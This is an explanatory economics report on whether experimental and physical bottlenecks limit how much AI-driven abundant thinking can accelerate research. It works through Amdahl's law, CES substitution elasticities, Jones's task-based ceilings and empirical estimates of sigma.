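# Research bottlenecks: do physical and experimental limits stop cheap thinking from speeding up technological progress?

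## What is a research bottleneck, and why does it matter for AI?

A research bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce while everything else a project needs becomes plentiful, and so sets the project's pace. If a laboratory has twenty chemists but only one overbooked mass spectrometer (an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass), the spectrometer is the bottleneck, and hiring another chemist will not remove it. Economists have studied such limits for decades, in factories, orchestras and national economies. The subject matters more now because artificial intelligence may make thinking, one of the inputs to research, extremely cheap. The economist Benjamin Jones notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that scientists already use AI tools to review literature, write code, build datasets and predict results. Technological progress could speed up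 enormously if a shortage of thinking is what holds it back, but the gain could be far smaller if something else does, or soon would.

### Thinking and everything else

Developing a cancer drug, one of Jones's examples, takes both cognitive labour and physical inputs. A team identifies a mutation that drives the tumour, works out the structure of the protein involved and how it behaves in the cell, and then looks for a compound that disrupts the protein with few side effects. It tests the compound in cells, then in animals, then in people. The cognitive labour is the ideas, design, analysis, coding and planning, whether they come from people or AI systems. The physical inputs are the rest: laboratories, instruments, materials, manual work, test subjects and computing hardware.

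Many research jobs combine thinking with physical work. A junior scientist may both design experiments and pipette, so payroll is only a rough guide to how much of research is thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the optimistic side of the debate, starts by using pay's share of US research spending, about 70%, as the weight of cognitive labour. It acknowledges that cognitive labour and human labour are different, but adds that AI might also take over some work that now counts as a non-labour expense.

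Physical experiments also take time, however quickly researchers think. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, writes in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that growing bacteria or cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months or more, and human trials often take years. A cleverer team may pick a better compound to test, but it still has to wait for the results.

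### The ten-month project

Suppose a ten-month project consists of six months of thinking followed by four months of experiments, and AI speeds up only the thinking.

| Speed of thinking | Months of thinking | Months of experiments | Total months | Project faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 0.06 | 4 | 4.06 | 2.46 |
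| Instant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

If thinking takes no time, the project runs 2.5 times faster, and further improvements in the AI can't make it any faster. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up in thinking, which makes the project 2.2 times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who was defending conventional computers against machines with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). If a fraction P of the original time goes on work that becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by

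1 / [(1 − P) + P/k],

which approaches 1/(1 − P) as k grows. In the example P is 0.6, so the limit is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

The 2.5-fold speedup assumes that the experiments still take four months. If faster thinking also produces a design that needs only half the experiments, the project takes two months and runs five times as fast as before. The example may also overstate the gain. If other teams were already using the laboratory during the six months of thinking, faster thinking only lengthens the queue for the instruments, and the field as a whole speeds up by much less than 2.5 times.

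### Complements and substitutes

Whether abundant thinking can stand in for scarce experiments is a question about substitution, for which economists have a standard vocabulary. Amodei borrows their reasoning with the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Planes and pilots are complements. In the extreme case, with C for cognitive labour and P from here on for physical inputs, output is the smaller of the two:

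output = min(C, P).

Perfect substitutes simply add up, as two brands of petrol do in a tank:

output = C + P.

Nearly everything real lies between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures where:

σ = (% change in C/P) ÷ (% change in the price of P relative to C).

If experiments become 10% more expensive relative to thinking, a laboratory with σ = 0.5 uses about 5% more thinking per experiment, and thinking's share of its budget falls. With σ = 2, it uses about 20% more, and the share rises. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Growth economists often use ρ = (σ − 1)/σ instead, which is negative for complements, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) do in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

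If σ is below 1, even unlimited thinking can speed up research only by a certain multiple while the physical inputs stay fixed. The ten-month project is an example, since Amdahl's formula is equivalent to σ = 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, the speedup has no limit. At exactly 1, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, extra thinking always helps, but by less and less.

### Why steady progress needs growing effort

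To get from one project to the progress of a whole field or economy, growth theory uses an idea production function, a formula that turns research inputs into a rate of technological progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with the simplest version:

growth rate of technology = α × S.

Here S is research effort (roughly, the number of scientists) and α is research productivity, the growth each scientist generates. If α were constant, a fixed number of scientists could keep technology growing at 2% a year forever.

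In the US data that Bloom and colleagues assembled, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, but the economy's productivity growth did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly. Research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Computer chips show the same pattern. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

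A small change to the formula captures this. Let A be the level of technology already reached, and write

growth rate = α × S × A^(−β), with β above zero.

If β is 1, each scientist adds half as much growth once technology is twice as advanced, so the field needs twice as many scientists to keep growing at the same rate. This is what economists mean when they say ideas are getting harder to find. They define an idea as a proportional improvement, so ideas can get harder to find even while the number of new gadgets and papers holds steady or rises. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title for their work would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

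Under this formula, steady progress requires growing research effort, which AI could supply. But a single jump in effort, however large, raises the growth rate most at the start, and the effect fades as technology advances and further improvements become harder.

Another difficulty is that S, the measure of research effort, combines thinking with physical inputs. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing total spending on research and similar intellectual work by the wages of college-educated workers, so spending on instruments and materials is counted as if it had hired more scientists. We therefore cannot tell from the 23-fold rise in S what would have happened if only the thinking had grown.

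*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research effort, S, as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical inputs. If thinking increases a thousandfold and physical inputs stay the same, research effort rises about 126 times. In the ten-month project, making thinking a thousand times faster speeds up the work by a factor of just under 2.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumed value of σ, which is 1 in the essay's formula and 0.5 in Amdahl's. The pay data behind the 0.7 can't settle which value is right, because they measure thinking's share of current spending, not how well thinking could replace laboratory work.

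### From horn players to AI

The idea is much older than the debate about AI. William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and activities where it hardly changes. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, takes two and a half hours of human work to perform, and audiences would object to using less. Because wages rise in both sectors, concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods such as air conditioners. Baumol showed that if people keep consuming the output of both sectors in fixed proportions, workers move into the slow sector. With a constant workforce, growth in the whole economy then falls towards zero, even though productivity in the fast sector keeps growing at the same rate. The modern worry about research is similar, with data analysis as the fast sector and clinical trials as the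 slow one.

Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, added that one badly done task can ruin the value of many good ones. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer's formula multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together. If ten tasks are each done well enough to preserve 95% of the product's value, the product keeps only 60% of its value, and perfecting one of the tasks raises that only to 63%. Quantity also can't make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Kremer wanted to explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries, and research hardly figures in the paper. Later economists took from it the idea of a weak link, an essential task that limits the output of the whole process when it is done slowly or badly.

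In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied these ideas to AI. They modeled research as a collection of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, some done by machines and the rest by people. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Under their preferred assumptions, a one-off increase in the share of automated research tasks raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate. If machines can do every research task, the same model produces explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

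In 2024 Amodei put the matter as a question that people outside economics took up: what are the "marginal returns to intelligence"? In other words, how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He offered a list of factors that limit the answer:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another because each builds on the last.
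- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- **Human constraints.** These include the law, the rules for clinical trials, and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

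He thinks only the last of these is absolute. He expects intelligence to get around much of the rest over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or by helping to build the bigger accelerator.

### What the two sides expect

People who expect physical inputs to limit the gain point out that some research tasks have already improved almost infinitely. Benjamin Jones observes that a computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economics has not advanced nearly as fast. Even AI research, which doesn't have to wait for animal studies, could run short of human labour, data or computing power for experiments, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

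The other side replies that a faster calculator is a poor guide to the effects of making all kinds of thinking abundant, including deciding which experiments are worth running and working out how to build better instruments. Amodei holds a moderate version of this view and rejects the idea that the transformation would happen overnight. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable.

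People who argue about bottlenecks often conflate three claims: that AI will not accelerate progress, that it will accelerate it only up to a ceiling, and that the acceleration will come late.

History supports the claim of no acceleration. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Slides by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), include a "business as usual" scenario in which AI is the latest in a series of great ideas that have kept growth from slowing. But bottlenecks alone are weak support for the claim, because they still allow a 2.5-fold speedup in the ten-month project. For there to be no acceleration at all, either thinking must not have been holding the field back, or ideas must be getting harder to find at a rate that cancels the gain.

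Even if bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up progress, the effect can still be large. In one of Benjamin Jones's calculations, machines account for a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If these perfect machines also took over 90% of the tasks that people now do, the limit would be 225 times, so it depends heavily on how much work remains for people. Jones also points out that raising yearly growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make living standards about 50 times today's after 150 years, compared with roughly 15 times at 1.8%.

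Charles Jones leans towards delay. In the essay that accompanies the slides, he argues that growth may well accelerate, but only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, draws on it in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) to argue that AI will add only modestly to total economic growth for the next decade or two. During that time, a delay and a low ceiling could look alike in the growth statistics. Afterwards, the growth rate would keep rising under a delay as more weak links were automated, but under a fixed ceiling it would level off however much AI improved.

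## How does one constant limit what unlimited thinking can achieve?

The formula that economists use for complementary inputs is a kind of average, and the bottleneck constant ρ determines which kind. Suppose a field has its usual amount of physical inputs, counted as 1, and a hundred times its usual amount of thinking, counted as 100. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula gives their ordinary average, 50.5, at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0 it gives their geometric average (the square root of their product), which is 10. At ρ = −1 it gives their harmonic average (the reciprocal of the average of 1/1 and 1/100), which is 1.98. The extra thinking adds less as ρ falls, and the result approaches 1, the smaller of the two inputs.

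### Deriving the ceiling

Let K stand for physical inputs and L for cognitive labour, the letters that economists normally use for capital and labour. The pace of research is then

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α is now the weight on physical inputs, a number between 0 and 1. It is simplest to measure everything relative to today, so that K, L and Y all start at 1. If laboratories pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add, α is also the share of research spending that goes on physical inputs.

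Now keep K at 1 and let L grow.

1. The formula becomes Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).
2. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is a fraction with L in the denominator. At ρ = −1 it is 1/L, and at ρ = −0.5 it is 1/√L. As L grows without limit, the fraction falls to zero.
3. The thinking term, (1 − α)L^ρ, therefore disappears, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ).
4. Because α is below 1 and 1/ρ is negative, α^(1/ρ) is a finite number above 1. This is the ceiling.

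With ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2 when α = 0.5 and 2.5 when α = 0.4, the same limit as in the ten-month project. Trammell and Korinek apply the same step to a whole economy. If capital is far more plentiful than labour and ρ is below zero, the capital term tends to zero and output depends on labour alone.

The argument fails if ρ is zero or higher. When ρ is zero, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α). With α = 0.5 and K = 1, Y is the square root of L, which grows without limit as L increases. If ρ is above zero, research could continue even with no physical inputs.

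### How soon the ceiling matters

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI development, takes K to be computing power and gives the ceilings for α = 0.5 shown in the table's last column. The other columns apply the same formula to smaller increases in thinking.

| ρ | σ | Thinking × 2 | × 10 | × 1,000 | × 100,000 | Unlimited |
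|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Across the rows of the table, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up research by between 33% and 41%, but the ceiling ranges from 2 to infinity. This makes it hard to predict the effects of AI from past data, because, as Forethought points out, the ratio of labour to capital in the data often varies by only about a factor of two. Over that range, ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −0.1 are almost impossible to tell apart, even though they imply ceilings of 32 and about 1,000 respectively.

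ρ also need not stay the same as thinking becomes more plentiful. Trammell and Korinek note that labour and capital may be easier or harder to substitute for each other when labour is abundant than when it is scarce, and that this may change over time. Assuming a constant ρ is a convenient starting point, but nobody has tested that assumption across a thousandfold change in the inputs.

Forethought concludes that the predictions for ρ between −0.2 and 0 differ little until thinking has increased by a factor of about 100,000, but they seem to diverge sooner. At a tenfold increase the gap is small: research speeds up by a factor of 3.2 with ρ = 0 and 2.8 with ρ = −0.2. At a thousandfold increase, research is three times as fast with ρ = 0 as with ρ = −0.2, and at 100,000 it is 16 times as fast.

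When ρ is close to zero, the ceiling is so far away that it is little help in predicting what will happen. Reaching half the ceiling takes 17 times today's thinking at ρ = −0.4, about 14,000 times at ρ = −0.2 and about 275 billion times at ρ = −0.1. In practice, a field with ρ = −0.1 would be limited by how much thinking it could get rather than by the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α, especially when ρ is near zero. If physical inputs make up 30% of spending instead of 50%, the ceiling rises from 2 to 3.3 at ρ = −1, but from 32 to more than 400 at ρ = −0.2.

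### Research as many tasks

In a formula with only two inputs, all thinking becomes abundant together. But AI might become superb at some research tasks and remain useless at others. Benjamin Jones therefore divides research into many tasks and combines their outputs with the same kind of average. In his version, ρ measures how much a slow task holds back the rest.

In his model people can do every task, and machines can do some of them. The machines include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if it delivers at least as much per dollar as a person would. It has a fixed budget, which it divides among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI then depends on three things:

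- **The share of tasks that AI can do.** When machines take over a task, researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain, so more of those get done.
- **How well AI does them.** A machine may be better than a person, or merely faster and cheaper, and for the laboratory's budget these come to the same thing.
- **The strength of bottlenecks,** which is ρ.

If machines become 1% more productive, progress speeds up by 1% times their share of research spending, whatever the value of ρ. Jones puts that share at about a third, since pay accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. This answers Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence, at least for small improvements. A large improvement brings proportionally less, because as machines get better they take up less of the budget and the other tasks matter more.

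Let s be the machines' share of spending. If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and do no others, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1 − s)^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

Jones mostly uses ρ = −1, which is close to an estimate he cites for the median research field. The exponent is then −2, so the ceiling on the speedup is 1 divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes on tasks the perfect machines cannot do. With two thirds of spending on these human tasks, the ceiling is (3/2)², which is how he arrives at 2.25. Machines that are far from perfect can still provide most of this speedup. By the same formula, a hundredfold improvement makes progress 2.04 times as fast.

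Even 2.25 may be too high for AI alone, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that a better AI would not replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the unchanged tasks account for five sixths of spending, and the ceiling falls to (6/5)², or 1.44.

Jones (2026) summed up the point as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. His example was a cancer project in which half the tasks become perfect, instant and free while the other half stay as they are. The harmonic average of one and infinity is two, so the project as a whole becomes only twice as productive.

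### Why a tenfold speed-up needs so much automation

The ceiling rises much faster when AI also takes over work that people now do. Let h be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still have to do afterwards. The ceiling becomes

[h(1 − s)]^((1 − ρ)/ρ),

and the rule for ρ = −1 works as before. If AI takes over 90% of human tasks, the remaining 10% account for one fifteenth of today's spending (a tenth of two thirds), and 15² is 225.

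| What infinitely productive machines can do | Share of today's spending on the remaining tasks | Ceiling at ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 |
| All of today's machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 |
| These and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| These and 50% of human tasks | 1/3 | 9 |
| These and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 |
| These and 99% of human tasks | 1/150 | 22,500 |

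The rows for 50% and 99% come from Jones's formula, but he does not work out those cases himself. The ceiling rises faster as more tasks are automated. Automating the first quarter of human tasks raises it from 2.25 to 4, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

Jones defines transformative AI by a tenfold speed-up because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the tasks left to humans account for no more than 1/√10 of today's spending, or about 32%. Human tasks now account for 67%, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them, however intelligent it is.

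Just above that threshold, with 60% of human tasks automated, machines must become about a hundred times more productive than today's to speed up progress tenfold. With 80% automated, they need to be only about ten times more productive. A laboratory above the threshold can therefore make up for less productive machines by automating more tasks, but a laboratory below it cannot reach a tenfold speedup however productive its machines become.

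Amodei has described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at many times human speed. In Jones's model at ρ = −1, even these AIs could not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the work people now do in it could not be done on a computer. Jones expects the effect to vary widely between fields. Nearly every task in pure mathematics and software design is cognitive, so the ceiling on the speedup there could be enormous, whereas drug development and particle physics depend heavily on experiments.

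The 50% threshold for a tenfold acceleration depends on the value of ρ, and it falls if bottlenecks are weaker. By the same formula, AI would have to take over about 30% of human tasks at ρ = −0.5 and about 22% at ρ = −0.4. At ρ = −0.2, infinitely productive machines would speed up research elevenfold without taking over any new tasks.

Automating more tasks without improving the machines also has a limited effect. Jones considers a field in which machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. If they took over the other half and were as cost-effective there as on their current tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If machines were only just worth using, automating everything would bring no gain. The result of 225 thus depends on AI being both widely applicable and extremely productive. If machines took over 90% of human tasks but were only ten times as productive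 as now, progress would be about 14 times as fast.

### Fixed quantities or a fixed budget

Different models can give different ceilings for the same ρ and the same cost shares. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the US economy as a whole; the Jones here is Charles, not Benjamin. They suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of the economy, and they leave the output of all other tasks unchanged. The economy then grows by a factor of

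(1 − s)^(1/ρ),

which is the ceiling α^(1/ρ) again, with α = 1 − s. At ρ = −1 this gives 1.5, against the 2.25 that Benjamin Jones finds for research when machines account for a third of the cost.

The difference arises because the laboratory can move money from machines to people. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on people. If the machines become infinitely productive, the same people can make progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory also needs to spend almost nothing on machines, because even a tiny quantity of them is enough, so it can use the spare $1 million to hire 50% more people. Once machines are no longer scarce, progress is proportional to the number of people, so the new staff speed it up by another factor of 1.5, for a total speedup of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

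In general, moving the budget to the unimproved tasks multiplies the fixed-quantity ceiling by 1/(1 − s). The cancer research example from the San Francisco talk leaves those tasks as they were, so its ceiling is 2. If the perfect half had cost half the budget and the project could spend that money on the other half, the ceiling would be 4.

The better ceiling to use depends on whether money can buy more of whatever is scarce. Benjamin Jones assumes that a laboratory can hire and buy at the going prices, because research is only around 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory in a field tried to buy the same instrument in the same year, its price would rise, and much of the spare money would go to the manufacturer instead of into more experiments. The outcome would then be closer to the fixed-quantity case, at least until the manufacturer had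 built more instruments. Some limits, such as how fast a mouse ages, would stay the same however large the budget.

People can move between tasks even when their total number is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a constant number of human researchers, who move from the tasks that AI can do to the remaining ones. If a fraction h of research tasks is left to people, the ceiling is h^((1 − ρ)/ρ) times what they could achieve without AI. The exponent is the same as in the fixed-budget formula because in both cases the freed resources go to the scarce tasks.

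Tadepalli's baseline elasticity is 0.61, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.64. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be about 370 times the speed of research with people alone. In his model, research approaches this ceiling only as computers supply more AI labour for the automated tasks, and that supply is limited. If computers supplied nine times as much labour as the human researchers, research would be only ten times as fast as with people alone. With a thousand times as much, it would be about 200 times as fast. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling, but it also spreads the available AI labour over more work.

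### If thinking becomes free

In Benjamin Jones's examples, machines are abundant and human tasks are scarce. Ideas, designs and analysis could instead become abundant while laboratories stay scarce. The same formulas would then apply, with physical inputs as the bottleneck. The figures below are this report's calculations, not Jones's.

Suppose thinking accounts for two thirds of the cost of research and physical inputs for one third, and AI makes thinking unlimited and free. With ρ = −1 and a fixed stock of laboratories and equipment, research can become at most 3 times as fast. If the money once spent on thinking can buy more physical inputs at the same prices, the field can triple them, and research can become at most 3 × 3 = 9 times as fast.

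| Thinking's share of cost | ρ | Thinking × 1,000, quantities fixed | Ceiling, quantities fixed | Ceiling, budget moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2/3 | −1 | 3.0 | 3 | 9 |
| 2/3 | −0.5 | 8.0 | 9 | 27 |
| 2/3 | −0.2 | 32 | 243 | 729 |

In the first row, pay covers manual work as well as thinking. If half of the two thirds spent on pay goes to manual work, thinking accounts for only a third of the total cost, and the ceilings fall to 1.5 and 2.25, the same as for perfect machines in the earlier examples.

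AI thinking will not be free either, since it needs chips and electricity. If a field had to spend a third of its budget on running the AI, it could only double its physical inputs rather than triple them, and at ρ = −1 the ceiling would be 6 instead of 9. On the other hand, the formula leaves out any gain from better-designed experiments, because it treats a laboratory's productivity as given.

A weaker bottleneck matters far more than any of these adjustments. Moving ρ from −1 to −0.2 raises the fixed-quantity ceiling from 3 to 243, although a field with a thousand times today's thinking would reach only 32.

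These multiples describe the initial speed-up. If ideas in a field get harder to find, progress that started out nine times as fast would slow down unless the field's research inputs kept growing.

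## How strong are bottlenecks according to the measurements?

Economists have published thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution σ, nearly all for capital and labour in ordinary production. Most are below 1, which makes ρ negative and implies a ceiling on output when only one input grows. Estimates for research are rare, and they vary. A study of scientific teams puts ρ near −1, while a study of US research capital and patents puts it between about −0.4 and −0.25.

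### Factories and whole economies

People arguing about AI often quote a σ of 0.7 for capital and labour in US manufacturing. It comes from a working paper by Oberfield and Raval (2014). The published version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

The method compares plants in US cities with different wages, since machines cost about the same everywhere. If wages are 10% higher in one city, and plants there use 4% more capital per worker, then σ is 0.4. Oberfield and Raval made this comparison with a census that covers more than 180,000 plants a year, and found a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants. High wages might be a result of better technology, so they repeated the comparison using only wage differences that arise from climate, geography or the growth of other industries. Those estimates were between about 0.3 and 0.6.

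The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher because customers can switch between plants. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines gain business from plants that rely on workers, and this accounts for roughly a third of all substitution. Similarly, a single laboratory may be unable to replace experiments with thinking, but funders can move money to laboratories whose methods need fewer experiments, so σ is probably higher for a field than for a laboratory.

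*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) uses growth rates instead of wage differences. It estimates a σ of around 0.5 from data on 61 US industries between 1987 and 2021.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of this literature, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but correcting for publication bias and two common choices of method lowered it to 0.3. Young also cites Knoblach and colleagues (2020), who reviewed US studies and considered values between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible. These values correspond to ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, the range Forethought uses as its starting point.

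Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, the bottom of the range, in their simulations of future growth. One of their two reasons is that σ here is the elasticity between tasks, which should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When wages rise, a firm can give some tasks to machines, so capital can replace labour even if no task can replace another. Estimates for capital and labour are therefore an upper limit on σ.

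Their second reason is that computers' share of US business income has fallen, from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen. This is evidence that σ is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3. If computing power had grown a thousandfold relative to everything else and computers had taken on no new tasks, the fall in their share would imply a ρ of only about −0.05. A σ of 0.3 means a ρ of −2.3, which would have reduced the share almost to zero unless computers had taken over a great many new tasks. They certainly took over some, but the income share alone can't show how many.

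### Teams of scientists and inventors

Benjamin Jones takes his ρ of −1 from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (2019). They used 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents to study how team members' past success combines in their joint work.

Ahmadpoor and Jones gave each person an index based on citations, the number of times that later papers or patents refer to their work. Many scientists publish both alone and with several different co-authors, so individual indices and the effect of teamwork can be estimated together. Ahmadpoor and Jones modeled the expected impact of a joint paper as an average of the members' indices, multiplied by a bonus for working as a team. They did not fix the type of average in advance, but chose the value of ρ, which determines it, that best fit the data.

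Suppose one scientist's papers usually get 10 citations and another's usually get 90. Leaving out the team bonus, their joint paper would get 50 citations under the ordinary average (ρ = 1), 30 under the geometric average (ρ = 0) and 18 under the harmonic average (ρ = −1). Ahmadpoor and Jones found that results typically lie near the harmonic average. Under that average, the joint paper would get only 20 citations even if the stronger scientist were infinitely good, but it would get 33 if the weaker scientist's usual count rose from 10 to 20.

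The estimated ρ was below zero in every one of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields studied, and about −1 in the median field. People also tend to team up with others who have similar records, as one would expect if a weaker colleague holds a strong scientist back so much.

This study is the best evidence that research has weak links, because it is large and its results are consistent across fields. But the student's low index may be a sign of a modest project rather than the cause of one. An eminent professor may put less effort into a student's first project than into a collaboration with another eminent professor, or may save the best ideas for the latter. Also, citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to progress.

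A bigger difficulty is that the study varied people, not machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and replies that the same analytic principles apply. The method does carry over, since one can estimate ρ by varying any input and observing the output. But the study's estimate measures how far one researcher's ability can make up for another's, and there is no reason why thinking and experiments should have the same ρ. Their ρ could be lower, because two scientists can do each other's work but no amount of analysis will grow a cell culture, or higher, because a good theorist may make nine out of ten experiments unnecessary.

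The result can even support optimism about AI. If AI could raise the weaker scientist's contribution to the stronger one's level, their joint paper would go from 18 citations to 90. Weak links among people are a reason to expect little from an AI that is brilliant at a few tasks, but a lot from one that is good at all the thinking. The study has no data on how soon the second kind of AI would run short of laboratories.

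Jones also defends his low value by arguing that even vast improvements in single tasks, such as observing with telescopes or computing in particle physics, have not sped up whole fields to match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most single tasks are a small part of research. In his matrix calculation example, the computer is about 40 million times faster than a person. If such calculations made up 5% of the cost of economic research, the predicted speedup would be 40 million to the power of 0.05, or 2.4, in the Cobb-Douglas case and 1.1 with ρ = −1. Since ideas have also been getting harder to find, it would be difficult to tell from the history of economics which speedup occurred.

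### Research capital, research labour and patents

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) give a more direct estimate in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They built a measure of the capital used in US research and development, and estimated how capital and labour together produced patent applications between 1968 and 2019. They found a σ of 0.7 to 0.8, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 to −0.25.

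This is much closer to the comparison between thinking and physical inputs, and it implies a considerably weaker bottleneck. If physical inputs account for a third of the cost of research and their quantity is fixed, the ceiling is 3 at σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1), 13 at σ = 0.7 and 81 at σ = 0.8.

Growiec and colleagues also attribute falling research productivity to a growing scarcity of the capital needed to find ideas, rather than to ideas becoming harder to find. If that is right, physical inputs were already holding US research back before AI arrived, even though the ceiling is fairly high. However, the evidence covers only one country over about fifty years, and the number of patent applications depends on patent law and company strategy as well as on inventions.

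The table compares the estimates. The last column shows how much unlimited thinking could speed up research if research had the same σ, physical inputs stayed fixed, and thinking and physical inputs had equal weight.

| Source | What replaces what | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti (assumed) | One task for another, US economy | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital for labour, 121 studies | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
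| Young | Capital for labour, 61 US industries | about 0.5 | about −1 | 2 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital for labour, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5 |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | One team member for another, median field | about 0.5 | about −1 | 2 |
| Growiec and colleagues | Capital for labour, US research | 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.43 to −0.25 | 5 to 16 |

### What labour's share of spending can show

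Pay makes up two thirds to 70% of research spending, but that share is compatible with any value of ρ, because it only supplies the weights in the formula. Changes in the share would be more informative. Suppose that all of today's two thirds is payment for thinking, and that AI then makes thinking ten times as plentiful while physical inputs stay the same. Thinking's share of the cost would fall from 67% to 17% if ρ is −1, fall to 56% if ρ is −0.2, and stay the same in the Cobb-Douglas case. Researchers could use budgets over the next few years to estimate ρ roughly, if AI spending is recorded separately from other computing and someone can work out how much the AI's thinking contributed.

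### Why the numbers may not carry over

**Confounding.** In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that data on output, inputs and their marginal products are not enough to determine σ, because technology may be changing at the same time. Young's figures for the US private sector illustrate the problem. Between 1987 and 2021, capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year, while wages rose by 0.9% a year relative to the cost of capital. These are linked by

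1.7 = σ × 0.9 + (1 − σ) × B,

where B is how much faster labour's productivity grew than capital's, in percentage points a year. If B was zero, σ is 1.9 and there is no ceiling. If B was 2.5, σ is 0.5. The data fit both equally well.

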